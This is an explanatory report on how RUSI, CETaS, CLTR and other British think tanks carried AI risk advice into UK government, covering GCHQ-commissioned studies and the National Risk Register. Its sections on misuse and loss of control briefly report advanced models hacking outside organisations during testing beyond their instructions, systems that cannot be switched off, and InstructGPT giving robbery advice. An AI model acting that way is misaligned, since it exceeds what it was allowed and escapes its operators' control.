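# How RUSI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and other British security think tanks carried AI risk into government

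## The organisations and the parts of Whitehall they advise

British think tanks have advised the UK government on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2020. Some are long-established defence and security institutes that cover AI among many other subjects, while the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was set up to work on extreme risks. Over the same period, the government added AI to its public register of national risks. In November 2023 it launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test the most capable models, and in February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Parliament has also heard proposals for emergency powers over AI. Much of the think tanks' advice came before similar government decisions, but that alone does not show that the advice caused them.

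Think tanks of this kind are intermediaries, organisations outside government that turn specialists' ideas into advice officials can use. Their staff read the technical and academic work, pick out what a department could act on, and write it up as a short recommendation. CLTR makes the usual argument for this work, which is that urgent business constantly pulls policymakers away from long-term problems, so government needs "extra hands".

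### RUSI, CETaS and CLTR

A group of military officers and politicians under the Duke of Wellington founded the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in 1831, and RUSI describes itself on its *Annual Reports* page as the world's oldest defence and security think tank. It is also by some way the largest of the three organisations. According to RUSI's *Annual Report of the Trustees* (2025), it employed 118 people at the end of March 2025, 66 of them researchers, and had 2,076 individual and 212 organisational members. Its building is at 61 Whitehall, among the ministries, and the Chief of the Defence Staff gives an annual lecture there. Its usual audience is the armed forces, civil servants, diplomats and the defence industry. In 2024–25 it issued more than 100 publications, but its staff also gave senior officials private briefings and papers, so some of its advice is not on the public record.

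AI is a modest part of RUSI's work. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and National Security* lists ten experts, spread across groups on cyber and technology, terrorism and conflict, and military sciences. They mainly study how states can gain a strategic advantage from AI, and their topics include target identification, insider threat detection, and AI's effects on cyber security and finance. In 2025 the trustees set out five areas for future research. None had AI in its title, and the closest was technological change on the battlefield and in the armed forces.

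The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, launched its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) in June 2022 to inform UK security policy. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, announced the launch in *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022), which includes praise from Paul Killworth, the government's deputy chief scientific adviser for national security. CETaS wrote one of its first papers, on how intelligence agencies might use publicly available information, with RUSI. Its researchers have since covered autonomous cyber defence, generative AI and biometrics. They also run a network that academics and practitioners can join for free, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Join the CETaS network*.

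CETaS writes mainly for people who work in national security, and it has closer ties to the state than an independent charity does. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, wrote to the Turing calling on it to refocus on defence and security, according to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute announces new programme to defend UK against cyber-attacks*.

CLTR is small and specialised. Its founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, had both been civil servants and had links with Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Mercer had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, according to CSER's *Angus Mercer*. CSER's *Sophie Dannreuther* records that she had worked in seven departments, most recently the Cabinet Office. CLTR was first called Alpenglow, according to the EA Forum, a site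 for effective altruism, the movement concerned with where money and effort do the most good. CLTR counts some of the movement's ideas among its influences.

CLTR's *Our Team* page listed 11 staff in May 2024, three of them with AI policy in their job titles. The others worked on biosecurity, government risk management, or running the organisation. CLTR defines extreme risks as "high impact threats with global reach" but does not currently focus on nuclear weapons or extreme climate impacts. Its main audience is the UK government. With so few people it cannot match RUSI's output, but its subject is much narrower, and comparing total headcount understates how much of its effort goes into AI.

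The three organisations also work together. In August 2023, a few months before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, CETaS and CLTR published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a joint guide for policymakers. They observed that the government's white paper on AI had promised light regulation while the prime minister was talking abroad about AI safety, and they attributed the mismatch to a lack of clarity about what the risks were.

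### Other British bodies in the field

The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former prime minister, mostly urges governments to adopt AI faster. In September 2026 it recommended AI-enabled intelligence and simulation at the centre of government, according to The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026). CSER studies threats that could end or permanently damage civilisation, and its researchers supply ideas more often than they draft policy. GovAI, which developed in Oxford, researches how to govern AI and trains people for the field. Alumni of its training programmes have gone on to AISI, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

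Chatham House, the foreign-affairs institute, treats AI as a diplomatic issue. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control over AI, with the support of the United States and China. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) assesses military power and treats AI largely as a military technology. RAND Europe, the Cambridge-based arm of the American research organisation RAND, does contract research for governments and other public bodies.

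These organisations share some of their people. GovAI's affiliates include CLTR's director of AI policy, an adviser at the Tony Blair Institute and a scientist at the Turing. *Future Proof*, CLTR's June 2021 report on extreme risks, had eleven authors, including the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and Jade Leung, who now holds a senior post at AISI. So when several organisations make the same recommendation, they may not have reached it independently.

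### Who receives the advice

Whitehall, the London street where the main ministries stand, is shorthand for central government. Several government offices deal with AI risk, and each can do different things about it.

The Cabinet Office coordinates the work of other departments. It is responsible for the government's classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes the National Risk Register, which is drawn from that assessment. In the register, officials score emergencies for likelihood and impact. A think tank that wants ministers to plan for an AI emergency as they plan for a pandemic or a flood has to persuade the Cabinet Office.

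For most of the period, a different department set AI policy. This was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), created in 2023, which also housed AISI and kept its own AI risk register. On 22 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke DSIT up. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. Online safety and disinformation went to the culture department, and science and innovation to an enlarged business department. The fact sheet does not include the national risk assessment among the functions leaving the Cabinet Office. AI strategy and the risk assessment therefore now appear to sit in one department, whereas advisers previously had to make their case to two.

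Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attends cabinet and works across the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The article also reports a warning from Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations. These departures affect think tanks too, since a private briefing is of little use once the official who heard it has left.

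Number 10, the prime minister's office, can settle a question that departments have argued over for months. The July changes also created an AI Taskforce close to it. Lord Vallance chairs the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), and Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports the appointment of Ollie Ilott as its lead official. In September, Leung became the Taskforce's security adviser and vice-chair of AISI, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced. (The Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023 was a separate body, which became AISI.) Officials can also reach the prime minister directly. The AI Security Institute (2026) addressed a letter to Burnham on 29 November, and Number 10 published it the next day. AISI is part of government,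 so it both competes with the think tanks for ministers' attention and reads their work.

GCHQ, the signals-intelligence and cyber agency, and the Ministry of Defence both use AI and defend the country against it. They have a practical interest in whether a system works, and they can pay for research on their own questions. For example, the UK government has announced a CETaS report that GCHQ commissioned with the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which gives ministers intelligence assessments. The Ministry of Defence also takes advice it has not paid for. CLTR gave it input on its AI strategy, according to Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving and recommends CLTR to them, so its profile is closer to a supporter's reference than to an independent check.

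Select committees are groups of MPs, peers or both who question witnesses and publish reports. They cannot make policy, though by convention the government replies to their recommendations. Researchers can study them more easily than private briefings because committees publish their evidence. CLTR has given oral evidence to the joint committee on national security strategy, and RUSI's *Our Purpose* says that MPs and peers regularly cite the institute's work in debates, questions and committees.

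### Misuse and loss of control

The phrase "AI risk" covers two concerns that call for different policies. Misuse is the hostile or careless use of AI by people, such as a criminal using a model to write malware or a hospital relying on a diagnostic tool nobody has checked. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. This can happen even to a competent, well-meaning operator, who may find that the system pursues something other than its instructions or can no longer be switched off.

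Governments already have intelligence agencies to watch hostile people, police to arrest them, and regulators to penalise careless firms. But in a loss of control over an AI system, these institutions have no adversary to deter. The proposals for dealing with it focus on the system itself, and call for testing before release, limits on what it may operate, and a dependable way to shut it down.

RUSI's researchers mention malicious use and "unintended consequences", but they mainly study what states and armed groups do with AI. CLTR names both concerns outright, and its examples of extreme risk include AI-engineered pandemics and "the handover of increasing control of important decisions to AI". Janjeva and colleagues found that experts were already voicing fears of political misuse and loss of control in 1972. They also proposed "red lines" in critical infrastructure, under which autonomous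 agents (systems that generate and carry out their own sequence of tasks) should not run functions such as the power supply or the nuclear deterrent.

Ministers have begun to draw the same distinction. In a speech on 12 October 2026, Narayan promised amendments to a cyber security bill to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks and, separately, from AI-powered threats, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The speech followed several cases in which advanced models had hacked outside organisations during testing. Such cases are hard to classify because they can involve both human carelessness and loss of control, as when testers leave a system a route to the internet and it then goes beyond its instructions.

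The distinction affects what counts as taking advice. A department that acts on a report about deepfakes has responded to a warning about AI risk without addressing loss of control.

### Directness and attribution

Directness describes how few intermediaries an idea passes through between its author and an official decision, how quickly it gets there and how little it changes. An intermediary is any person or organisation that passes the idea on, so an academic's proposal that goes to a think tank, then to a select committee and then to a department has two. Time runs from the idea's first publication to the decision. Fidelity depends on whether the decision keeps the original mechanism and scope or only the general theme.

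Two dated texts are enough to measure how long an idea took to pass from one to the other and, roughly, how faithfully it was reproduced. It is harder to count the people or organisations that passed it on, because that requires knowing the route, and some people write for one organisation while advising another, which makes the count less clear.

A policy can draw directly on a think tank's work without being legally binding. The Ministry of Defence could copy a think tank's paragraph into a strategy within a month, but the strategy would place no legal duty on an AI company. An Act of Parliament can bind a whole industry, even when ten years of committees and redrafting have left little of the original proposal.

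Attributing a policy to an organisation's advice means judging that without it the policy would have been absent, later or different. This is difficult when others have given the same advice. For example, a think tank might publish a report recommending that water companies keep a manual override on any AI system that runs a treatment plant, and a year later the government might make this a legal requirement. If a trade union, an engineers' institution and a committee of peers had also asked for this before the decision, it would be hard to tell whether the think tank's report had made a difference.

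The think tank can truthfully tell its donors that the government did what it recommended. But officials may have got the idea from the engineers, or may already have been drafting the rule when the report came out. An accident at a foreign waterworks may have prompted everyone at once. Or perhaps no single request was necessary, but four together made the rule hard to refuse. In that case, the think tank contributed something even though the government would have made the rule without it.

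Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

- Dated drafts, emails and minutes. If the override appears in a departmental draft from before the report, the report did not originate it, though it may still have sped it up.
- Distinctive content. Four bodies asked for an override, but if only the think tank proposed a test of it every six months and the law requires exactly that, the detail probably came from the think tank or from a source the two shared.
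- Testimony from the officials who made the decision, preferably people with no later job at the think tank and no reason to flatter it.
- The origin of the report. If the department commissioned it, the idea may have started inside government and come back with an outside author's name on it.
- The think tank's other recommendations. One success among forty proposals is weaker evidence of influence than one among three, and organisations seldom publicise the failures.
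- Comparable cases without the think tank. If ministers imposed the same rule on gas companies, about which it had written nothing, its report on water probably made little difference.

The best of this evidence is the hardest to get. Freedom of information law lets departments withhold material on policymaking where they judge that the public interest favours secrecy, and the law does not cover GCHQ.

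## Research commissioned by the security agencies

In April 2020 RUSI published research on AI that GCHQ had paid for. Ten months later GCHQ published its own paper on AI ethics, which cited the RUSI research and repeated some of its language. RUSI's advice thus reached the agency quickly and with little change. However, the advice was about how to use AI, and at the time neither RUSI's researchers nor GCHQ treated loss of control as a practical problem.

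### RUSI's 2020 study for GCHQ

GCHQ wanted an independent evidence base for future policy on AI in national security. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020) drew on consultations with the intelligence agencies, other departments, the police, the armed forces, companies, academic and legal experts, and civil society. Most of the material came from confidential interviews and focus groups, so readers often cannot trace a finding to its source. The authors also omitted or "sanitised" some content in consultation with the project's partners. They said this had not influenced their conclusions, but nobody outside the project can check that.

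They identified three ways in which the agencies could use AI:

- **Administration.** AI could take over routine work in personnel, finance and logistics. It could also help the agencies' overseers, for example by searching a database's logs for signs that staff had used it improperly.
- **Cyber security.** Traditional antivirus software compares files with a list of known threats. A system that has learned what normal activity on a network looks like can flag an attack that nobody has seen before, and can respond faster than a person.
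- **Intelligence analysis.** Software could transcribe and translate intercepted speech, pick out faces and objects in video, sift the data that agencies collect in bulk, and look for patterns in the behaviour of individuals.

Babuta and colleagues warned most firmly against systems that predict what a particular person will do, such as whether a suspect will carry out an attack. They concluded that building such systems was "neither feasible nor desirable". Terrorist violence is rare, so a model has few past cases to learn from, and the attackers in those cases had such different backgrounds and motives that researchers had found no consistent profile. A statistical model may also discard an important fact about one person because it was not significant in the historical data. Predictions can be poor even when data is plentiful. The paper cited a large collaborative experiment on predicting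 how people's lives turn out, in which the best machine-learning predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

This advice went against a trend in counterterrorism. After the 2017 attacks in London and Manchester, MI5 and the police had proposed a "step change" in their use of data. Lord Anderson, who reviewed their progress in 2019, wrote that behavioural analytics was "here to stay" and might identify suspects the authorities would otherwise have missed. Babuta and colleagues agreed that AI could help with work on individuals, provided people made the judgements. They recommended "augmented intelligence", in which software gathers material from several sources and flags items for an analyst to review.

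RUSI's researchers also considered what enemies might do with AI, and grouped the threats as digital, political and physical. Their examples included malware that keeps changing to avoid detection, deepfake videos released before an election, and terrorists' use of commercial drones to carry explosives. The same three headings appear in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and other bodies, which the researchers cited repeatedly. The institute was known for its work on extreme risks, so RUSI's researchers were already drawing on that field, at least for its account of misuse.

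Much of the study dealt with privacy. British law requires the agencies to show that an intrusion is necessary and proportionate, but the authorisation procedures focus on the collection of data. AI applied later could reveal much more about the people in a dataset than anyone had foreseen. Babuta and colleagues therefore wanted the agencies to reassess the intrusion whenever they used a new method on old data, and to monitor the combined effect of several automated systems, which might together intrude far more than any one alone.

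Experts disagreed about whether automated processing of data intrudes on privacy at all. In a court case brought by Liberty, the civil liberties group, the government had argued that no "meaningful" intrusion occurred until someone selected data for examination. Liberty called that position dangerous and artificial. The paper took a position closer to Liberty's and advised the agencies not to assume that automated processing was less intrusive than human reading.

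The study's annex lists 19 examples of existing advice on AI ethics, from sources as varied as the Treasury and Google, but the authors thought that little of it told an organisation what to do in practice. They called for guidance specific to national security, with standard procedures for testing a tool in the setting where staff would use it. They wanted this guidance to fit within the existing system of oversight, and warned that excessive layers of oversight could stifle innovation. They proposed neither a new regulator nor a new law, so GCHQ could accept most of their recommendations without giving up any power.

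They gave little weight to loss of control. They reported wide agreement that general AI, meaning a machine with the reasoning and adaptability of a human brain, was "many decades away", if it was achievable at all. They also complained that speculation about unrealistic worst cases was overshadowing valid ethical concerns. On human control, they worried that an analyst might defer to a system's output until the decision was in effect automatic. This can happen even when a program does exactly what its designers intended, so the remedy is better training and clearer displays of error rather than a means of shutting the system down.

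### GCHQ's 2021 paper on AI ethics

GCHQ set out its own position in *Pioneering a New National Security*, published on 25 February 2021, according to Northumbria University's web page *Cited in GCHQ report 'Pioneering a New National Security'*. The university, Oswald's employer, lists the citation there as an impact on public policy.

There is good evidence that GCHQ used the RUSI study. The agency acknowledged funding it and wrote that the design of its AI systems "takes into account" the findings. It expected its approach to resemble the augmented intelligence model recommended by "a range of research partners, including RUSI". One GCHQ passage is close to a copy of the study's wording. Babuta and colleagues had written that designers must enable "non-technically skilled users" to interpret "key technical information", such as margins of error, and GCHQ used both phrases and the same example.

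GCHQ's paper also borrowed a definition of AI, reporting that RUSI preferred to define it as technology that "enables machines to perform highly complex tasks effectively". RUSI's researchers had taken this from Paul Martin's book *The Rules of Security* and credited him in a footnote, but GCHQ's paper gave the definition without his name. The omission is minor, but it shows how easily an official text can credit an idea to the organisation that passed it on.

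The match is looser on privacy. Babuta and colleagues had asked for internal processes to monitor the combined intrusion of several AI systems. GCHQ used their phrase, "cumulative intrusion risk", but presented it as something that "some fear" and made no specific promise to monitor it. The agency did say that it assessed necessity and proportionality both when it trained software on operational data and when it applied the software, but it described this as existing practice, so the practice cannot be attributed to RUSI.

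GCHQ also promised an ethical code of practice for AI, staff training, and a way to refer difficult cases upwards. These measures broadly matched the guidance RUSI's researchers had called for. But GCHQ wrote that it was using the Alan Turing Institute's work to shape the code, and it took its general approach to AI ethics from a framework the institute had published in 2019, before the RUSI study.

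The preference for augmented intelligence has even more possible sources. RUSI's researchers quoted a team at Palantir, the data-analysis company, which had recommended it in October 2019, and Cressida Dick, the head of the Metropolitan Police, who endorsed it in February 2020 "in line with many other people". Two GCHQ officials had also published an article in October 2019 called "GCHQ Embraces AI, but not as a Black Box", so the agency was already cautious before RUSI published its conclusions. The study probably supplied wording, outside support and a more developed argument for a position GCHQ already leaned towards. GCHQ might well have published a similar paper without it.

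GCHQ made an exception for cyber defence. It pointed out that a cyber defence system often has to respond almost instantly, and that few analysts would want a firewall to wait for a human to approve its decision. The rule that a person should be in charge of every action therefore applied more to intelligence about people than to the defence of networks. GCHQ compared machines with general intelligence to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and called them "firmly the stuff of science fiction".

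### CETaS and AI in intelligence assessments

Researchers at CETaS, a centre at the Turing, took up the same line of work, and all three people who wrote the RUSI study later wrote for the centre. In 2023 GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned CETaS to study what to tell a minister when an intelligence report relied on AI. By then this question concerned the agencies more than whether to use the technology.

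*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is based on seven months of interviews with people in the agencies and in the government bodies that assess intelligence, and on a tabletop exercise in which senior officials reacted to AI-derived intelligence in a simulated scenario. The officials' technical knowledge varied greatly. They generally had more confidence in AI when it identified an event than when it explained the cause, and they trusted its output more when other sources confirmed it.

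Hughes and colleagues strongly favoured adopting AI. They argued that declining to use it risked breaching professional standards, because the standards require intelligence analysts to cover the available material comprehensively and people can no longer read all of it. But AI adds to the uncertainty already present in intelligence work. Its outputs are probabilities, it makes mistakes when the data are incomplete or skewed, and often nobody can see how it reached a conclusion. The organisation that writes an assessment must still answer for these weaknesses.

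The paper made six practical recommendations, most of which named the office that should act. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for analysts, should write guidance on describing uncertainty in AI-derived material and on when to mention that an assessment relied on AI. Analysts should keep the main text readable and supply technical detail on request. The government's intelligence assessment academy should find out what training analysts needed, and ministers and senior officials should receive basic training too. Experts should offer a short optional briefing before high-stakes meetings. The last recommendation was a formal accreditation programme, so that agencies would rely only on systems that met minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency.

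The foreword is unusual evidence of access to the top of British intelligence. Madeleine Alessandri, chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, signed it together and called the report "groundbreaking". Their praise does not show that they carried out any of the recommendations. They also agreed with the researchers on the main point, making the case for AI themselves and warning that the agencies would otherwise "risk drowning in data".

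Hughes and colleagues traced their subject back to the 2020 RUSI study but left out some of its caution. Their introduction lists behavioural analytics as one of RUSI's three "priorities" for augmented intelligence, but omits the study's conclusion that agencies should not try to predict individual behaviour. A reader who knew the study only from this summary could take it as an endorsement of behavioural analytics.

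### The 2023 briefing by CETaS and CLTR

CETaS's August 2023 briefing with CLTR had a much wider scope. Its opening pages acknowledge support from the Turing's defence and security programme and mention no outside client. The five authors included Ardi Janjeva, who had worked on the RUSI study, and Shahar Avin, who had worked on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Janjeva and colleagues wanted a framework that covered both the everyday harms of AI and its possible catastrophes. They divided the life of an AI system into three stages and described the risks at each.

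The design, training and testing stage comes before anyone outside the developer uses the system. Its risks include the use of personal data without consent, weak security, environmental damage, and dangerous capabilities combined with misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its designer intended. An invented example in the paper is a medical AI that looks for drugs to prevent cancer and chooses ones that kill healthy cells as well as cancerous ones. According to the paper, there was no known method of ensuring that a system would follow its designer's exact intentions.

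They also gave the real example of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, harmless and truthful. It still gave detailed advice on committing a robbery when a user asked. Researchers suspected that its training had included too few harmful questions and that it had in effect learned to be informative even when the information was dangerous.

At the deployment and usage stage, people start to rely on the system or abuse it. Accidents can happen because the system operates in unfamiliar conditions, because its goal differs subtly from the developer's, or because nobody can properly monitor or control it while it is running. Criminals may use a drug-discovery model to design toxins. An error rate that is harmless in advertising can deny people help when a public body uses a similar algorithm to allocate benefits.

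Longer-term deployment and diffusion covers harm that no single system causes. AI could put people out of work, entrench discrimination, make reliable information harder to find, push rival states into taking risks, and concentrate wealth in a few companies. People who routinely delegate decisions to machines might also lose the judgement they would need in an emergency.

The briefing sets three goals for policy, each with three recommendations:

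| Goal | What policymakers should do |
|---|---|
| Create visibility and understanding | Expand developers' reporting to regulators; collect and share analysis of AI incidents systematically; measure trends such as job losses and the pace of innovation |
| Promote best practices | Encourage training methods that protect privacy; develop impact assessments before release and monitoring afterwards; coordinate the watermarking of AI-generated content |
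| Establish incentives and enforce regulation | Invest in AI assurance, through which developers show that their systems are trustworthy; draw red lines for autonomous agents in critical infrastructure; explore licensing, registration and liability |

Janjeva and colleagues' central argument was that government must not only regulate AI sector by sector but also act earlier, on how companies develop and first release their most capable models. They reasoned that sector regulators see a system only when a hospital or a bank, for example, wants to use it, and that nobody can foresee all the ways a general-purpose model with perhaps thousands of uses might fail. In 2020, RUSI's researchers had asked for guidance tailored to one sector. Three years later, with one of the same authors, CETaS and CLTR called rules of that kind necessary but insufficient.

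The briefing also shows why the two research organisations, which were advising the government on frontier models, wanted more reporting from developers. It gives the size of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as 1.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI had not published this basic fact about the best-known frontier model, so the organisations relied on a post on Medium, a blogging site.

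The framework deliberately does not rank risks or compare their size. This made it easier for people worried about discrimination and people worried about catastrophe to accept the same document, but a minister with money for two measures would not learn from it which two to choose. Only one of its twelve kinds of risk, dangerous capabilities and misalignment, covers loss of control at length, though the discussion of accidents also includes it. Still, the framework treated loss of control as a problem for present policy, which RUSI's researchers and GCHQ had not done. In April 2026 CETaS returned to the most capable models with a report on the next wave of frontier AI.

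### RUSI's work since 2025

RUSI has continued to write mainly about how states use AI. In April 2025 it published Kenneth Payne's *AI and National Security: Risks and Opportunities for the UK*. Werner (2025), in *AI's Expanding Role in UK National Security*, an article on a company's website, says it covers the potential and the urgent challenges of integrating AI into national defence. If so, the report starts from the adoption of AI, as the GCHQ study did, and fits the topics RUSI lists for its AI experts, which centre on strategic advantage.

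AI adoption and loss of control sometimes overlap as subjects. An army that gives an AI system authority over weapons or communications has more to lose if the system stops following orders, so advice on careful adoption can also reduce the danger from loss of control. But researchers studying how to adopt AI usually assume that the institution will remain in command of it, and they examine whether the system is accurate, lawful and secure against enemies. None of the commissioned studies was designed to examine whether it might work against its own operators.

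RUSI also gives ministers a place to speak. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, gave a speech there in April 2026. The minister reaches RUSI's usual audience, and the institute gains attention and a chance to ask questions. Such a speech is evidence of RUSI's standing but poor evidence of its influence, because ministers and their departments decide what goes into it. Crediting RUSI with a policy that Kendall announced would require an earlier RUSI text that proposed it and some sign that her officials had used that text.

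### The client's choice of question

GCHQ paid for the 2020 and 2024 studies, gave the researchers access, and had a reason to read the results, which removes some doubts about the studies' influence. A think tank that sends a department an unrequested report can be sure of none of this. But the client also chooses the question in commissioned research. GCHQ asked how intelligence agencies might use AI and later, with the Joint Intelligence Organisation, how to present AI-derived intelligence to decision-makers. Both questions can be answered well with little discussion of loss of control.

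Babuta and colleagues can reasonably reply that they consulted civil society groups, thanked Eric Kind, a surveillance expert, for comments on an earlier version, and reported Liberty's case against the government. They also told their client not to try to predict individual behaviour, although others in counterterrorism were interested in doing so. Because RUSI published the study, campaigners and MPs could hold GCHQ to its conclusions, which they could not have done with a consultant's private memo.

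This reply works better for the 2020 study than for its successor. For the later study, Hughes and colleagues drew their interviewees and focus groups from the intelligence agencies and government assessment bodies, so outside critics had less opportunity to object. Publication also lets readers dispute what the authors wrote about margins of error, but it is less likely to reveal a danger that the terms of the commission left out.

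The client's question is a likelier reason for the omission than the date of the work. In 2020 most security specialists had little reason to think about systems that act on their own for long periods, which might explain the first study's omission. But the 2024 study also kept to errors, bias and uncertainty, although CETaS had by then written about misalignment with CLTR. The 2023 briefing had no outside client, but it also had different authors from the other two studies, so comparing the three documents cannot show how much of the difference was due to CLTR.

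## Think-tank recommendations compared with the national risk register

CLTR chose its own research questions, whereas GCHQ set those in the research it commissioned. In *Future Proof*, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) asked the government to change how it assesses national risks so that extreme ones, including those from AI, would get proper attention. Over the next five years, the government extended the time horizon for part of the assessment, added AI to the public register and published a separate analysis of long-term risks. These changes resemble what CLTR wanted, but a House of Lords committee and researchers at Oxford and Cambridge wanted much the same. The government still classes AI as a chronic risk, and the register does not score chronic risks.

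### How the register scores a risk

For the 2023 National Risk Register, officials worked directly from the classified National Security Risk Assessment for the first time. Dowden, the deputy prime minister, wrote in the foreword that they withheld information only when they had a specific reason, such as a threat to national security.

The UK government published the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the current edition, on 14 July 2026. It covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The government does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive risks, so a risk missing from the register may still be in the classified assessment.

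For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. In the river flooding scenario, a large urban area stays flooded for two weeks and loses electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

The responsible department then estimates the chance that this scenario will occur within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious acts such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because malicious threats change faster. In the 2023 edition departments used data, modelling and expert analysis for these estimates, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. Officials score likelihood and impact separately, each from 1 to 5:

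| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

Each boundary between likelihood bands is five times the one below it, so an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two or three and still land in the right band or the next one. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The most severe harms largely determine the score. For example, officials rated the impact of a new entry, cyber attacks against data centres, as moderate, which meant up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber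 Warnings*.

Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the results. To plan for emergencies, officials pick scenarios that represent the main dangers rather than trying to list everything that could go wrong. They then prepare for the consequences these scenarios share, such as a loss of power.

The register scores only acute risks. In October 2025 Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, described these as discrete events that might occur in the next two to five years and would need an emergency response, according to *Climate Change* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, which reproduces parliamentary records. Chronic risks are continuing problems that wear away the economy, security or way of life over many years. The guide gives climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI as examples.

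The UK government has had a separate document for chronic risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, since July 2025. It covers 26 risks, including "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote it and decided that probability estimates worked less well for chronic risks. They reviewed the literature, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. The analysis explains how AI might make cyber attacks worse, but it does not give AI a score comparable with those for floods or pandemics.

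### The recommendations of *Future Proof*

Ord and his co-authors recruited specialists for each chapter. Jess Whittlestone, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung contributed the AI chapter. They divided AI's risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks, such as a concentration of power in a few companies. They added that a human-level AI whose goals did not match human values would be an extreme risk in itself. The three AI proposals they priced would have cost a total of £2.3 million a year.

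In the chapter on risk management, Sam Hilton, a researcher affiliated with CSER, criticised the national assessment for tending to exclude future and low-probability risks, defining the reasonable worst case unclearly, and not measuring how vulnerable the country was. The main example was Covid-19. The latest register had estimated that an emerging infectious disease other than influenza could cause up to 100 deaths.

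The chapter's main remedy was the "three lines of defence", a structure common in finance. Small units in the departments would manage extreme risks day to day. A chief risk officer would assign each risk to a minister and check the minister's plans, and an independent institute would audit the whole system. Ord and colleagues took the model from a paper he had written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

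Three months later the government published its National AI Strategy, in which it undertook to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", a broadly capable system that does not share human aims. It also tasked the Office for AI, a government unit, with coordinating the assessment of long-term AI safety. *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021), CSER's response to a Cabinet Office consultation, quoted both commitments and welcomed the strategy's support for monitoring AI.

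AI first appeared in the register in August 2023, according to Tech Monitor (2023). The government described the risks as "spanning chronic and acute" and gave misinformation and lower economic competitiveness as examples. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers did not know what to do about it. He wanted a sub-committee of the national security council to track it. In July 2026 Jones, by then chief secretary to the prime minister, presented the new edition to Parliament.

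That edition had seven new risks, including cyber attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* linked them to the spread of more sophisticated AI. According to the guide, AI can automate cyber attacks, which makes them faster and allows less skilled attackers to carry them out. AI therefore appears in the current register mainly as something that makes other emergencies more likely or more serious.

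In the table, "adopted" means the government took up the same measure with the same scope. "Partly adopted" means it did something narrower or different with a similar purpose, and "absent" means the official risk documents contain no equivalent.

| *Future Proof* recommendation | Later official position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI and anticipate its effects (£600,000 a year) | The National AI Strategy supported monitoring and gave the Office for AI a coordinating role | Partly adopted |
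| Bring AI experts into government and Parliament through a fellowship scheme (£1.5 million a year) | AISI employs scientists to evaluate advanced models | Partly adopted |
| Test the safety and security of AI and computer systems throughout their lives (£200,000 a year) | In October 2026 ministers promised to use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems | Partly adopted |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command; change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons | No equivalent in the risk documents | Absent |
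| Make the national assessment capture extreme and long-term risks | A five-year horizon for non-malicious risks, and a separate analysis of chronic risks | Partly adopted |
| Define the reasonable worst case clearly | A one-sentence definition, with no threshold for "highly unlikely" | Partly adopted |
| Rate vulnerability as well as likelihood | The register scores likelihood and impact only; the Chronic Risks Analysis describes vulnerabilities in words | Partly adopted |
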